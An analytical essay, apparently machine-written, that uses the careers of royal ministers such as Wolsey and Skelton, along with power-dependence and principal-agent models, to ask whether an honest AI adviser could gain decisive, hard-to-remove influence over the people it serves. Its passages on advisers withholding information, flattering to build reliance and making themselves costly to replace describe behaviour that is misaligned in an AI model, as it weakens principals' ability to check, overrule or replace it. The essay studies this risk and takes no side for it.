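# Did powerful advisers dominate through honest service or through intrigue?

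## The question, the terms and the tests

Kings, emperors and presidents all depend on advisers, and now and then one adviser has ended up making most of the decisions. Historians call these people chief ministers, favourites, chancellors or viziers. They held real authority, meaning control over what happened, while the ruler kept the formal right to decide. Some lasted a few months and others decades, and a few seemed impossible to dismiss.

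There are two standard explanations for how these advisers came to dominate. The first is that they were so good at the work that the ruler stopped asking anyone else. The second is that they lied to the ruler, filled the government with their own people and frightened off rivals. Most careers contain some of each, which makes it hard to tell which one made the adviser dominant.

### The claim about honest advisers

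The question now has a practical use because people who build AI systems write rules of conduct for them, and many of those rules forbid wrongdoing. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI models from a written specification, has an example in which the model must not deceive the people it works for, manipulate them by bypassing their capacity to reason, or give vague answers to avoid controversy.

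The claim under test is that an adviser who never lies, bribes or threatens could still gain decisive influence, so rules against wrongdoing would not prevent it. Suppose the advice is honest and usually better than what the person being advised would have decided alone. That person checks it a little less each month and slowly forgets how to manage without it. Even a scrupulous adviser also has to choose which of many true and balanced things to mention, and that choice influences what the person decides.

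Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, puts some mathematics behind the worry. Oberman imagines an AI that can do nothing except give advice. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes with use:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η measures how much a message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), so an adviser who builds reliance four times as fast as it fades ends up deciding four cases in five. The adviser need not lie for this to happen. Oberman points out that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person already meant to do, in which case checking individual pieces of advice would not catch it. But Oberman's examples of messages that build reliance include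 flattery, and the mathematics cannot settle whether plain good advice has a large η or only flattery does.

History offers some evidence on that point. A ruler held the right to decide, while an adviser knew more and did the work. Political theorists call this a principal-agent problem. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* suggests, half seriously, that AI alignment is the same problem under a new name, and uses the slave soldiers who seized Egypt in the thirteenth century as its test case. Those soldiers used force, so they are poor evidence about advice. Ministers are better evidence because their careers are over, most of them served rulers who had every right to dismiss them, and some of those rulers tried to do so.

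If every dominant minister relied on lies, a personal following or threats, then rules against those things would do much to prevent such dominance. If even a few became dominant honestly, the rules would miss cases like theirs, and how much that matters depends on how common such careers were. Whether findings about courtiers also apply to software is a separate question.

### Dominant, indispensable, unremovable

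An adviser is dominant when their recommendations settle most of the important decisions, even though the ruler could still decide otherwise. An adviser is indispensable when the ruler would lose a great deal by replacing them. That replacement loss is the value of the adviser's work minus the value of the best substitute's, plus the disruption of changing over. An adviser is unremovable when the ruler wants them gone but either cannot dismiss them or thinks dismissing them would do too much harm.

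Dominance and indispensability are different, though people confuse them. A king who signs whatever his old tutor recommends, out of habit or boredom, has a dominant adviser, but the tutor is not indispensable if a dozen other men could advise the king just as well. An engineer who alone understands the harbour defences may be indispensable, yet the king may never consult him about anything else. A ruler can also dismiss an indispensable minister and put up with the loss, perhaps without having guessed how large it would be.

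An adviser can be shown to be unremovable only if the ruler wants the adviser out, so a minister's forty years of service to a contented king do not show it. These definitions also don't distinguish between a ruler who fears losing good work and one who fears a threat, so the adviser's conduct needs a separate scale.

### Five grades of conduct

The grades run from the cleanest to the worst.

- Honest service: competent work and truthful advice, with nothing hidden from the ruler, no personal following and no threats.
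- Self-entrenchment: making oneself costly to replace without lying or breaking rules, for example by training no deputy or keeping knowledge unwritten.
- Patronage: using control of posts and rewards to build a following that owes its position to the adviser.
- Deception: giving the ruler false reports, or keeping back what the ruler would want to know.
- Coercion: threatening the ruler, or threatening the people who might replace the adviser.

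Intrigue means deception, coercion, and patronage that leads appointees to look to the minister, not the ruler, for their next promotion. Such patronage can be hard to identify, because filling posts is part of a chief minister's job. The claim about honest advisers concerns honest service and self-entrenchment. Self-entrenchment is the awkward case, because a treasurer who keeps the accounts in his head tells no lie and breaks no rule but still leaves the king worse off.

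### Four questions for every case

1. What did the adviser do that others of equal skill did not?
2. Did the ruler try to remove them?
3. What did removal cost?
4. Would the position have survived without the intrigue?

Comparing advisers with their peers matters because courts had many clever people and many schemers. If everyone at a court found jobs for their cousins, that practice does not explain why one man rose above the rest. Attempts to remove an adviser matter because a long tenure alone is as consistent with a happy ruler as with a trapped one. The harm a ruler suffers after removing an adviser is the closest we can get to measuring how indispensable the adviser was, though the ruler learns this too late to use it in the decision.

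Nobody can say with certainty whether an adviser owed his power to intrigue, because we can't observe the career he would have had without it. The most useful evidence comes from cases where his schemes failed but he stayed in power, and from cases where they succeeded but he fell anyway.

### Why court sources mislead

Most surviving testimony about royal advisers comes from people who had a stake in them, and the errors run in both directions.

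Complaints against ministers are often complaints against kings. Accusing a king of bad government was dangerous and gave him no graceful way to back down, so rebels and petitioners blamed his "evil counsellors" instead. Polydore Vergil describes a case in Book 27 of his *History of England*. When Henry VIII came to the throne in 1509, people besieged the palace to reclaim money that his father's officials had taken from them in fines. The council could not satisfy them all, so it imprisoned two of the officials, Richard Empson and Edmund Dudley, to calm the public. Both men pleaded that the old king had given them the task, but they were beheaded anyway.

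In the 1520s, after an expensive campaign in France, Henry VIII's government demanded a sixth of people's goods, and riots followed. The rioters argued before the council that the king's chief minister had broken the law by taxing without Parliament. Henry, who had needed the money for his war, declared the complaint just and pardoned them.

A ruler who had killed a minister, on the other hand, needed a plot to justify the killing. In 1380 the first Ming emperor of China executed his chancellor, Hu Weiyong, on a charge of conspiring with foreigners to take the throne, and then abolished the office of chancellor. The purge extended to the records of the case, and The China Project's *How a 14th-century purge consolidated imperial power in the Ming dynasty* quotes the historian Edward Farmer as saying that it is impossible to determine exactly what crimes Hu committed. Modern records can have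 similar gaps, as the dispute over the files of the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover shows.

Flattering accounts distort the record in the opposite direction. Ministers wrote memoirs, and their secretaries and servants wrote lives of them, often after a minister's disgrace had ruined the writer's prospects too. These writers attribute the minister's whole career to hard work and loyalty, and hardly mention the following that the minister built.

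It is best to give most weight to statements a witness had no reason to invent, such as an enemy's admission that the minister was able, a friend's unguarded remark that he was greedy, or a foreign ambassador's advice to his own government about whom to see first.

### Thomas Wolsey

Thomas Wolsey, a butcher's son from Ipswich, ran the English government under Henry VIII for about fifteen years. He became archbishop of York in 1514, and a cardinal and lord chancellor, the highest legal officer in the kingdom, in 1515. Henry dismissed him in 1529.

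Vergil describes Wolsey's rise as a court manoeuvre that got out of hand. Richard Fox, the bishop of Winchester, was losing influence to the earl of Surrey, who clung to the young king and passed the favours he received on to his own relatives. Fox wanted a counterweight, so he picked Wolsey, a royal chaplain he barely knew, and got him a post in the household and a seat on the council. Wolsey then set out to win the king's favour. He played the lute, danced, told jokes and entertained Henry at his own house, where he kept telling him that when many men govern, each is out for himself. Wolsey said one man should run the government and leave the prince free for study and honest pleasures.

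Vergil goes on to make worse accusations against Wolsey. In his account, Wolsey took to sitting on a gold throne. He stopped the crown from forgiving the duke of Suffolk's debts, so that the duke would stay obedient. He sent Richard Pace, the king's secretary, on one embassy after another to keep him away from the king. He lied to a delegation from the House of Commons about a tax. And he started the king's divorce from Catherine of Aragon because she had criticised Wolsey's way of life.

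Vergil had a grudge against Wolsey. He had once supported him, and *Preface, Section 6*, Brewer's introduction to a Victorian edition of the king's papers, cites a letter of May 1514 in which Vergil was lobbying in Rome to get Wolsey a cardinal's hat. The two later fell out, and Wolsey put Vergil in the Tower of London, where he remained when the hat reached the city in November 1515. Vergil also dedicated his history to Henry, and he portrays him as a well-meaning prince repeatedly led astray by others. Like other humanist historians, Vergil composed speeches for his characters. He placed some of the most damaging lines in private talks between Wolsey and the king that he could not have heard.

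The admiring account is by George Cavendish, Wolsey's gentleman usher, who stayed with him after his fall when others left. In *Life and Death of Cardinal Wolsey* (1905 edition), Cavendish remembered a master who had "reigned a long season" and ruled the king's affairs by wisdom. But Cavendish joined the household only in 1526, so he saw just the last four years and heard about the rest from other people. He wrote the account in the 1550s.

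Wolsey's friend Cavendish and his enemy Vergil nearly agree about how he rose. Cavendish says the young king took to Wolsey because he was the councillor most ready to do what the king wanted, while Vergil says Wolsey offered to run the government for him. Either way, Wolsey had noticed Henry's dislike of routine business and was willing to do the work himself. Peter Ackroyd, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Cardinal Thomas Wolsey*, describes him getting up at four in the morning and working for twelve hours at a stretch. Even Vergil concedes that Wolsey's law court had a good reputation at first, when he was clearing unfinished cases and punishing people who brought false accusations.

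Later books add fewer independent witnesses than they seem to, because they often reuse earlier stories. *The conversion of the cardinal?* (2016) traces two rival stories about Wolsey to writings of the late 1540s and 1550s, and elements of both appear in Shakespeare and John Fletcher's play about the reign. The Venetian envoy Giustinian is a better witness, because he had to do business at that court and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. *The History of the Reformation* reproduces his remark to his government that if he had to neglect either the king or the cardinal, it would be better to neglect the king.

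Peter Gwyn argued in his biography *The King's Cardinal* that this picture is wrong. He presented Henry as in charge throughout, Wolsey as a loyal servant who obtained even his papal powers in order to give the king control of both church and state, and court factions as barely existing. The historian Geoffrey Elton, whom Gwyn attacks in the book, disagreed. Elton (1990), in *These many summers in a sea of glory*, granted that there was a good deal of truth in the account of Henry, but added that many things happened against the king's wishes and often without his knowledge. He thought Gwyn had asserted Wolsey's selflessness without proving it, since Wolsey openly grieved at losing his papal office. He also thought too many contemporaries disliked Wolsey for a historian to dismiss them all. Penguin's *Peter J Gwyn* quotes J. J. Scarisbrick calling the book a masterpiece and Christopher Haigh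 calling it indispensable, although publishers choose which praise to quote.

Henry's letters partly fit Gwyn's picture. In 1514 he wrote to the Pope that he could do nothing of the least importance without Wolsey. When the Pope finally granted Wolsey the cardinal's hat, Henry wrote that nothing in his life had given him greater pleasure. Brewer concluded that the king wanted the promotion as much as Wolsey did. That may be right, but the first letter was a request for a favour, and Wolsey may well have helped draft both.

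Vergil's own stories help more, because in them the king gets his way whenever he pays attention. Wolsey had the courtier William Compton sent to the Scottish war, hoping that Henry would cool towards him, but Henry called Compton back after a few days. Henry gave way to the rioters over the tax. After the lie to the Commons, he rebuked Wolsey and said he would soon manage his affairs without a lieutenant, and Wolsey was humble until the king had calmed down. Vergil wanted Henry to look good, so these scenes are not fully reliable. Together with Giustinian's remark, they still suggest that Wolsey settled most business and that Henry could overrule him whenever he cared to. That arrangement counts as dominance by Wolsey, and most of what Gwyn says about Henry is compatible with it.

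Wolsey stood out from his equals because he worked long hours, freed the king from paperwork and had a good deal of charm. Patronage is a poor explanation, since Surrey had been handing royal favours to his relatives before Wolsey arrived and still lost. Fox had long experience and a seat at the centre of government, but he drifted back to his diocese. Most of the schemes in Vergil date from after Wolsey's rise, so they can explain at most why he stayed in power. Most of the lies were to members of Parliament or foreign princes. The clearest case of Wolsey shading the truth to Henry himself is a report on his embassy to France, which Vergil calls "tailored to suit".

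Henry made one serious attempt to remove Wolsey, and it succeeded. By 1527 the king wanted the Pope to annul his marriage to Catherine. That year the troops of the emperor, Catherine's nephew, sacked Rome and took the Pope prisoner. Elton adds that Wolsey's foreign policy had left Henry without useful allies when he needed them. The Pope still sent a cardinal, Lorenzo Campeggio, to hear the case in London with Wolsey. Catherine refused to accept Wolsey as a judge and appealed to Rome, the hearings produced no verdict, and Henry began to suspect that the two cardinals were stalling.

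In October 1529 Henry took the chancellorship from Wolsey and gave it to Thomas More. The king's lawyers charged Wolsey with praemunire, an offence under a fourteenth-century statute against using the Pope's authority at the king's expense. The case rested on his work as papal legate, the office that had made him so powerful in the church, though he had exercised it for years with Henry's approval.

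The dismissal did Henry little harm. Nobody took up arms for Wolsey, and many of his people looked for new masters. Elton could see no real trace of Wolsey's work within two years of his death. But the dismissal did not solve the problem that had led to it. Henry did not get his annulment until 1533, and by then he was relying on Thomas Cromwell, who had learned the work in Wolsey's service.

Wolsey would probably have kept his place for most of those fifteen years without the scheming. He kept it when the move against Compton failed, and again when his 1526 plan for a small council travelling with the king came to nothing. He lost it when he could not deliver what Henry wanted most, even though he still had his offices, wealth and clients. But his rivals might have got to the king sooner if he had not kept some of them in debt and others abroad, and the sources are too partisan to rule that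 out.

After Wolsey fell from power, the suspicion of intrigue only harmed him. Henry let him go north to his archdiocese in 1530. That November the king's officers arrested him for treason, accusing him of secret dealings with the Pope, and he died at Leicester on the way to London.

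## How competence turns into bargaining power

Wolsey's long hours made him useful to Henry VIII, but many useful people have no power over their employers. An excellent cook can still lose the job if the kitchen has another just as good. Good work gives power only under certain conditions, which sociologists and economists have studied for about a century.

### The expert and the amateur

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing about bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, compared the ruler to a "dilettante" facing an expert, because officials work in the administration every day and the ruler sees only what they bring to him. He thought this applied to any master, whether a king, an elected president or a parliament, but that absolute monarchs were the most dependent on their officials. A constitutional king can at least hear public criticism of his officials, while an autocrat has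 to rely on what the officials themselves tell him. Weber's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

Frederick's officials hardly served him honestly, but the same gap in knowledge exists when officials are loyal. A king who cannot tell whether a tax will raise as much as his treasurer promises must either trust the treasurer or forgo the tax.

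Weber also saw that being needed does not by itself give someone power. If it did, he argued, slaves would have held power wherever the economy ran on slave labour. Although a state needs officials, it seldom needs a particular one. An invading army can keep a conquered country's administration running by replacing the people at the top. Monarchs usually had many candidates hoping for promotion, so they could easily replace an awkward official, and an official without private wealth could not afford to risk his post by resisting. Rulers also used experts to check each other, and some made them argue out each question in council. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never went to his ministers' meetings. He read their written submissions and wrote his decisions in the margins.

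Weber's account therefore fits officials as a group better than it fits any one of them. A single adviser's power depends on who else the ruler could turn to.

### Dependence and alternatives

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a short theory on that point. His central rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba

B's dependence on A grows as B wants more of what A can supply, and shrinks as B can get it elsewhere with less trouble or expense. A treasurer who can raise loans has a great deal of power over a king at war. He has much less once peace comes or a second financier turns up, even though his skills haven't changed. Emerson concluded that power belongs to the relation between two people, and that calling someone powerful means little without naming the person they have power over.

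Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other, whether or not it ever tries. This power becomes visible only when one party asks for something the other does not want to give. An honest minister who never makes such a demand could therefore have enormous power and leave almost no trace of it in the records. Emerson also described how the weaker party may change its values so that giving way hurts less. A king who at first yields to his minister over foreign policy may come to believe in the policy. They then no longer disagree about it, but the king needs the minister as much as before.

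Dependence runs in both directions, so a second equation, Pba = Dab, also applies, and whoever depends less on the other has the advantage. Henry wanted Wolsey's work, but Wolsey depended on Henry for nearly everything he had.

Emerson lists four ways to correct an imbalance, and each has an obvious version at court. The king can care less about what the minister supplies, for instance by giving up the war the minister finances. He can find or train someone else. He can give the minister titles and honours, which are easy to grant and make the minister value royal favour more. Or he can close off the minister's other options, perhaps by agreeing with neighbouring princes that none of them will employ him.

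This theory explains power largely by scarcity. Emerson thinks the decisive reason a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder is that good pitchers are harder to find, not that pitching matters more. If he is right, an adviser gains more power from a lack of rivals than from the importance of the job.

### Breweries and packaging factories

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned similar ideas into a theory of why some departments of a company have more say than others. They proposed that a department's power comes from a combination of conditions:

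- It copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt other people's work.
- It is central, meaning that many other activities depend on it.
- It is hard to substitute, because nobody else can do what it does.

Competence gives a department bargaining power when it helps the department cope with uncertainty that affects others. A department that keeps orders steady when the market swings protects all the others, and it gains power from doing this, not from merely facing an uncertain market. It would lose that advantage if the other departments could buy the same protection from an outside firm. The equivalent at a court would be a minister who could reliably find money for a war when nobody else could, while the army, the navy and the king's household all depended on that money.

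In 1989, Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the idea began with a textbook footnote about a forthcoming book by Michel Crozier. Crozier, a French sociologist, had watched maintenance workers gain power in factories because only they could repair the machines. Hickson proposed to develop and test Crozier's suggestion, and a team of five at the University of Alberta spent 22 months on it.

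*Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) reported the test of the theory. The team chose small breweries and then packaging factories because each had the same simple set of departments, and it gathered data by several methods. Hickson remembered the results as clear and easy to explain. He also thought the theory became popular because it put what people already found obvious into a usable form.

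Stewart Clegg, one of Hickson's doctoral students, became a leading critic. He took the questionnaire to Webster's Brewery in Halifax, in the north of England, and put its questions to the senior managers, who seemed nervous. About a week later the press reported that a much larger brewer was taking the company over, and Clegg suspected that the managers had let him in because they thought he already knew about the takeover. In *Tales of power*, written with Berti, Clegg recalls realising that the questionnaire's abstract categories were not the ones the managers used.

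Clegg's wider objection, in *Doing power work*, is that the Alberta studies produced numbers about hypothetical situations and neglected real ones. A questionnaire about who influences which decisions cannot pick up issues that nobody raises because they expect a refusal, or the rules that people use against each other. Clegg had once worked on a building site where the joiners' agreement excused them from working in "inclement weather" but didn't define the term. Bad management had cost the joiners their bonuses, so when a little snow fell, they put down their tools and went back to their hut, which a score for their carpentry skill would not have predicted.

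Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, adds that the theory explains how managers influence one another within a structure of power that it takes for granted. In the Halifax takeover, for example, a department could cope brilliantly, be central to the brewery and have no substitute, yet still have no say in whether the owners sold the company. A king's right to dismiss his minister resembles the owners' right to sell. The Alberta theory can help explain why one minister had more say than another, but it cannot show that the more influential minister was safe from the king.

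Researchers also disagree about whether power should be studied pair by pair. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that departments got their power from their place in the organisation's overall flow of work, not from the balance of dependence between any two departments. If the same holds for a chief minister, counting only the people who depend on him directly would underestimate his power, because a delay at his desk also holds up people who never deal with him.

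### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the question from the ruler's side. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines when a person with the formal right to decide will leave the real authority to someone else.

In their model, a ruler and an adviser face several projects that look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one would do serious harm. Each puts in some effort to learn what all the projects are worth. The ruler succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e. A ruler who knows the facts picks the project he likes best, whatever the adviser thinks. If only the adviser knows, he proposes his own favourite and the ruler approves it, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

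The adviser's proposal therefore decides a share of cases equal to

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the ruler is informed on 20% of matters and the adviser on 90%. The ruler decides 20% of matters, the adviser decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72%, and nothing happens on the remaining 8%. This involves no lies or threats, and the ruler makes no mistake, since approving the adviser's proposal is his best choice whenever he lacks the facts.

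The ruler approves only because he and the adviser want roughly the same things. Aghion and Tirole write B for what the ruler gains from his own favourite project, and α for the fraction of B that he can expect from the adviser's favourite. If α is 0.8, the ruler in the example can expect 0.2B from the matters he decides himself and 0.72 × 0.8B, or about 0.58B, from those the adviser decides. Without an adviser he could expect only 0.2B. If the adviser's favourite projects usually harmed the ruler, an uninformed ruler would do better to refuse them all.

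The model also gives a reason why good advice leads to less checking. The ruler's benefit from a slightly better chance of knowing the facts is proportional to

(1 − αe)B

With α at 0.8, the ruler gains 0.6B from studying a matter himself if his adviser is informed half the time, but only 0.28B if the adviser is informed 90% of the time. Since the ruler has other things to do, he studies less when the gain is smaller. A better adviser thus gains real authority both because he knows more and because the ruler looks into fewer matters himself. Oberman's equation does not settle whether a ruler's reliance on an adviser requires flattery. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the ruler comes to rely on good advice without flattery, but this is a derivation that assumes a perfectly rational ruler, not evidence about real ones.

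Overload and urgency also strengthen the adviser's position, because a ruler with too many matters to handle, or too little time for each, learns less about them. The ruler may even benefit from staying a little ignorant, because ministers may stop bringing ideas to a king who second-guesses everything. The adviser's reward for finding a good project is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the chance that the ruler will overrule him. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that reward halves, and the adviser puts in less effort.

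A more worrying result is that an abler adviser has more to lose by educating the ruler. Aghion and Tirole ask when an adviser would volunteer background information that makes it easier for the ruler to study the matter himself. Let e be the probability that the adviser is informed, and β the fraction of his own benefit that he still gets when the ruler chooses. A self-interested adviser gains by sharing only if β is greater than e. If he is informed half the time, he must expect to keep more than half his benefit, and if he is informed 90% of the time, more than 90% of it.

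An honest adviser would share the information even though doing so reduces his power, since withholding what the ruler wants to know counts as deception. If his briefings raise the share of matters the ruler knows about from 20% to 50%, while the adviser still knows about 90%, the adviser's share of the decisions falls from 72% to 45%. A duty to inform the ruler therefore limits how far an honest adviser can dominate, provided the ruler reads the briefings.

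The percentages also give every matter equal weight, which no court did. A king who studies the most important fifth of his business may give up very little control by letting a minister settle the rest, but he gives up a great deal if he spends the same effort on hunting rights and seating plans instead.

### When a ruler keeps an adviser

Knowing more than the ruler gives an adviser influence while he holds the post. His bargaining power depends on what the ruler would lose by dismissing him.

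Let V be the value of the adviser's work, S the value of the best substitute's work, and C the cost of replacing him. Let D be the danger the adviser brings, such as the chance that he will side with a rival prince. Let K be the concessions he gets, such as estates, or policies the ruler would rather not follow. D and K include only the danger and concessions beyond those a substitute would bring, and all five quantities use the same units.

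A ruler who keeps the adviser ends up with V − D − K. A ruler who dismisses him ends up with S − C. Keeping him is the better choice when

V − D − K > S − C

Moving the terms around gives

V − S + C > D + K

The left side is the replacement loss. A ruler who makes this comparison keeps an adviser as long as the replacement loss exceeds the danger and concessions combined.

Suppose the adviser's work is worth 100, the best substitute's is worth 70, and the disruption of switching would lose the ruler another 10. The replacement loss is 100 − 70 + 10 = 40, so the ruler will put up with almost 40 units of danger and concessions before dismissing him. Now suppose the adviser has trained a deputy whose work is worth 95 and who knows the business well enough that switching would lose only 2. The replacement loss falls to 100 − 95 + 2 = 7. The adviser's work is as good as before, but he has lost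 more than four-fifths of his bargaining power.

A mediocre adviser can be in a stronger position than a brilliant one if he is harder to replace. If his work is worth 50, the best replacement's is worth 5, and switching would lose another 10, the replacement loss is 50 − 5 + 10 = 55. These numbers illustrate Emerson's point about the pitcher.

The replacement loss is also the most an adviser could extract. How much he gets depends on what he would lose by leaving, and a minister who would go from a palace to a prison cannot hold out for the full 40.

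For an honest adviser who poses no danger and asks for nothing beyond ordinary pay, the right side of the condition is close to zero, so the ruler has reason to keep him even if the replacement loss is 7, or 1. Such a minister could stay for decades and decide 72% of everything while having almost no bargaining power. He needs a large replacement loss only when the ruler has a reason to want him gone. Dominance therefore requires a much smaller replacement loss than unremovability does, and an adviser can reach it by being slightly better than the next candidate. A rule against threats would stop an adviser from using a replacement loss of 40 to demand concessions, but the ruler would still lose 40 by dismissing him.

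Real rulers had to guess most of these numbers. Nobody knew what S was because the substitute had never held the post, and the king could get much of his information about the candidates from the minister they would replace. We also can't assume that V and D are independent, because in Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model of dictators and their viziers, skill itself makes betrayal more likely.

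Cromwell had learned the work in Wolsey's service, so Henry's replacement loss was closer to 7 than to 40. As far as anyone knows, Henry had not arranged this as a precaution.

### How often is anyone irreplaceable?

The loss from replacing a worker is hard to measure, because employers tend to dismiss the people they can most easily spare. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, got around this by studying workers who died unexpectedly. They used German social security records to identify 33,786 full-time workers who died before 65 with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. All worked in firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They matched each one with a worker who did not die, of the same age, sex, education level and pay bracket and in a firm of the same size, and compared what happened in the two firms.

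They looked at the surviving colleagues' pay. If a firm can hire an equally good replacement at the going rate, a worker's death gives it no reason to pay the survivors more. If outsiders are poor substitutes, the firm has to try harder to keep the people it still has.

The survivors' pay rose by about €173, or 0.6%, in the year after a death, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years their combined extra pay came to nearly €3,300, about 13% of what the dead colleague had earned in a year. Employers paid the survivors a little more because they had become harder to do without, though none of them had schemed for the money or asked for more responsibility.

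Jäger and Heining then used a model of wage setting to estimate how much replacing a worker must cost for firms to behave this way. The result was about two years of the dead worker's salary. Surveys usually put firms' spending on hiring and training at about one month's pay, but that figure excludes the knowledge lost with the worker. The two-year estimate depends on the model, and it falls to about one year's salary if some of the extra pay went to survivors working longer hours.

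The effect on pay varied widely between jobs and was largest when the worker who died had a specialised occupation that few others in the area shared. In occupations where experience pays well, colleagues in the same line of work gained about €440 in places with few such workers and €111 in places with many. When a highly specialised worker died, colleagues in other occupations lost about €364 in the first year, presumably because their work was worth less without the specialist. Managers are the closest equivalent to ministers in the data. Their deaths also seem to have lowered the pay of colleagues in other occupations, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

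In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on an earlier version of the results, Jäger argued that the survivors' pay stayed high for years because newcomers need time to build the skills of long-serving colleagues. If the only problem were finding a recruit, the effect should have ended once the firm had hired one.

Most of these workers, then, could be replaced, but at a high cost. We cannot learn from the study how many people are irreplaceable, because it follows only firms that stayed in the records throughout. It would exclude a workshop that closed after losing the one person who could run it.

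Courts differ from these firms in important ways. Jäger and Heining left out government bodies and churches, and their records do not cover civil servants. The records also cut off the highest salaries, and the typical worker who died was a 47-year-old man with an apprenticeship who earned about €26,000 a year. A firm can advertise a vacancy across a whole region, but a king's labour market was very thin because he had to choose from the few people who had the skills, the rank and his trust. If the German pattern applies to courts at all, it suggests that ministers were harder to replace than the average employee, but it gives no estimate of how much harder.

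A death also differs from a dismissal. A dead worker cannot hand over the files or train a successor, so the cost of changing over is probably higher than for a minister who leaves on good terms. A dismissed minister, however, can join a rebellion. The German data are relevant to the left side of the condition, V − S + C, but don't measure the danger on the right side, which was often the larger worry for a king.

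## Advisers with a record of honest service

An honest minister may keep his post for decades even when the ruler would lose little by replacing him, but long-serving ministers can differ greatly in power. An adviser has wide influence if the ruler follows his advice on most matters. He has survived an attempt at removal if someone with the right to dismiss him tried and gave up. He can defy the ruler if he gets his way even after the ruler has firmly decided against him.

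An official can have wide influence and still be easy to overrule. A prime minister might follow his advice on forty treaties and then ignore it about a war. The claim about honest advisers is mainly about influence, but it would be much more alarming if honest service also enabled advisers to defy the people they serve.

Oscar Skelton in Canada, Maurice Hankey in Britain and Zhuge Liang in third-century China all became powerful advisers and have reputations for honesty. Admirers helped build those reputations, so the evidence against the three men deserves as much attention as the evidence for them.

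### Oscar Skelton

Skelton ran Canada's Department of External Affairs from 1925 until his death in 1941. When he started, Canada governed itself at home, but Britain still expected the whole Empire to follow a single foreign policy. Skelton, a former professor of politics and economics at Queen's University in Ontario, wanted Canada to make its own decisions. He reported directly to the prime minister, who was also the foreign minister. For most of the period that was the Liberal William Lyon Mackenzie King, and from 1930 to 1935 it was the Conservative R. B. Bennett. Malone (2014), in *Top Dog at External*, considers both Skelton's long tenure and his way of working unthinkable today.

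The department was small enough for one man to read all its paperwork. In the early 1920s its headquarters had a staff of 33, more than half of whom dealt with passports. In a chapter of Donaghy and Carroll's *In the National Interest*, Skelton's biographer Norman Hillmer describes how Skelton ran it. Skelton reviewed every paper his officers wrote and every message that came in or went out. The officers had overlapping jobs and all answered directly to him. King sometimes interviewed the best applicants but hardly noticed them once they had joined. Every memorandum he saw from the department came from Skelton.

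Skelton owed his rise to hard work and ability, but also to agreeing with King. Other people had the expertise for the job. Loring Christie had been the department's legal adviser and the government's chief analyst of foreign affairs for a decade, and in 1923 he probably knew the work better than Skelton did. But he never won the prime minister's confidence, and he soon left. Sir Joseph Pope, who held the top post before Skelton, was willing to put his minister's views before his own, but he was past his best and lacked Skelton's energy. Skelton had courted King since 1919, when King became Liberal leader. After hearing Skelton lecture in January 1922, King wrote in his diary that he had the knowledge and "the right point of view". Skelton then did all the preparation for the Imperial Conference of 1923.

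#### The case against his good name

Skelton was a party man who had worked for the Liberals for years. Stos, in *Parliamentary Bookshelf*, notes that some historians have dismissed Skelton's main paper for the 1923 conference as the work of a partisan hack. In the constitutional crisis of 1926, when the governor general refused King an election, Skelton encouraged King to stay on as prime minister, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Oscar Douglas Skelton*. A permanent official who expected to serve both parties should probably have kept out of it.

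Skelton was also more ambitious than he looked. Hillmer found that he had told a colleague as early as 1909 that he wanted to head the department. *The Grey Man In A Grey Suit*, Blacklock's Reporter's review of Hillmer's biography, mentions an angry memo that Skelton wrote and secretly filed away. In Carleton University's *Portrait of Canada's Top Civil Servant*, Hillmer calls Skelton a man of integrity but describes his ambition and drive as the most important things about him.

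In at least one case, Skelton told King what he wanted to hear. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, decided to negotiate with Hitler in person over Czechoslovakia, and King was jubilant. Crowley (2025), in *The Thin Raiment of the North Atlantic Triangle*, found that Skelton called the move "a splendid stroke" to King but wrote to his family that it was still a gamble. The two statements are compatible, so this was not quite a lie, but Skelton gave King only the favourable part of his opinion. Crowley concludes that Skelton had succeeded in managing King that autumn.

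His appointments look better. From 1927 Skelton recruited officers by competitive examination, and he told one candidate, the future prime minister Lester Pearson, that a man could reach the highest posts without private money or political influence. The law gave war veterans preference, but he applied it only to those who had passed the written exam. He still controlled the results, because he set the questions, marked the answers and usually chaired the interviews. Hillmer thinks the process was partly designed to find people who shared Skelton's nationalism. Skelton also made some appointments without a competition, including that of Hume Wrong, the well-connected grandson of a former Liberal leader. The early recruits mostly revered Skelton, but Wrong was a notable exception. Skelton seems mainly to have wanted clever people who agreed with him about Canada, rather than a personal following.

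#### Did Bennett try to remove him?

The Canadian Encyclopedia quotes Bennett as recalling that he took office meaning to replace Skelton, and "then I began to find that I couldn't get along without him". He added that Skelton knew everything. The entry gives no date or source for the remark. Stos, reviewing Hillmer's edition of Skelton's papers, gives a slightly different account, in which Bennett had misgivings about Skelton, clashed with him over policy and considered firing him before finding him indispensable. The encyclopedia entry also mentions Hillmer's work, so the two versions may not be independent.

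Bennett's remark deserves some weight because it was awkward for a Conservative to admit that he had needed a Liberal, though it was also a graceful way to explain to his party why he had kept one for five years. Bennett does not order Skelton's dismissal or choose a successor in either account, so Skelton survived only an intention to remove him, which is weaker evidence than surviving an attempt.

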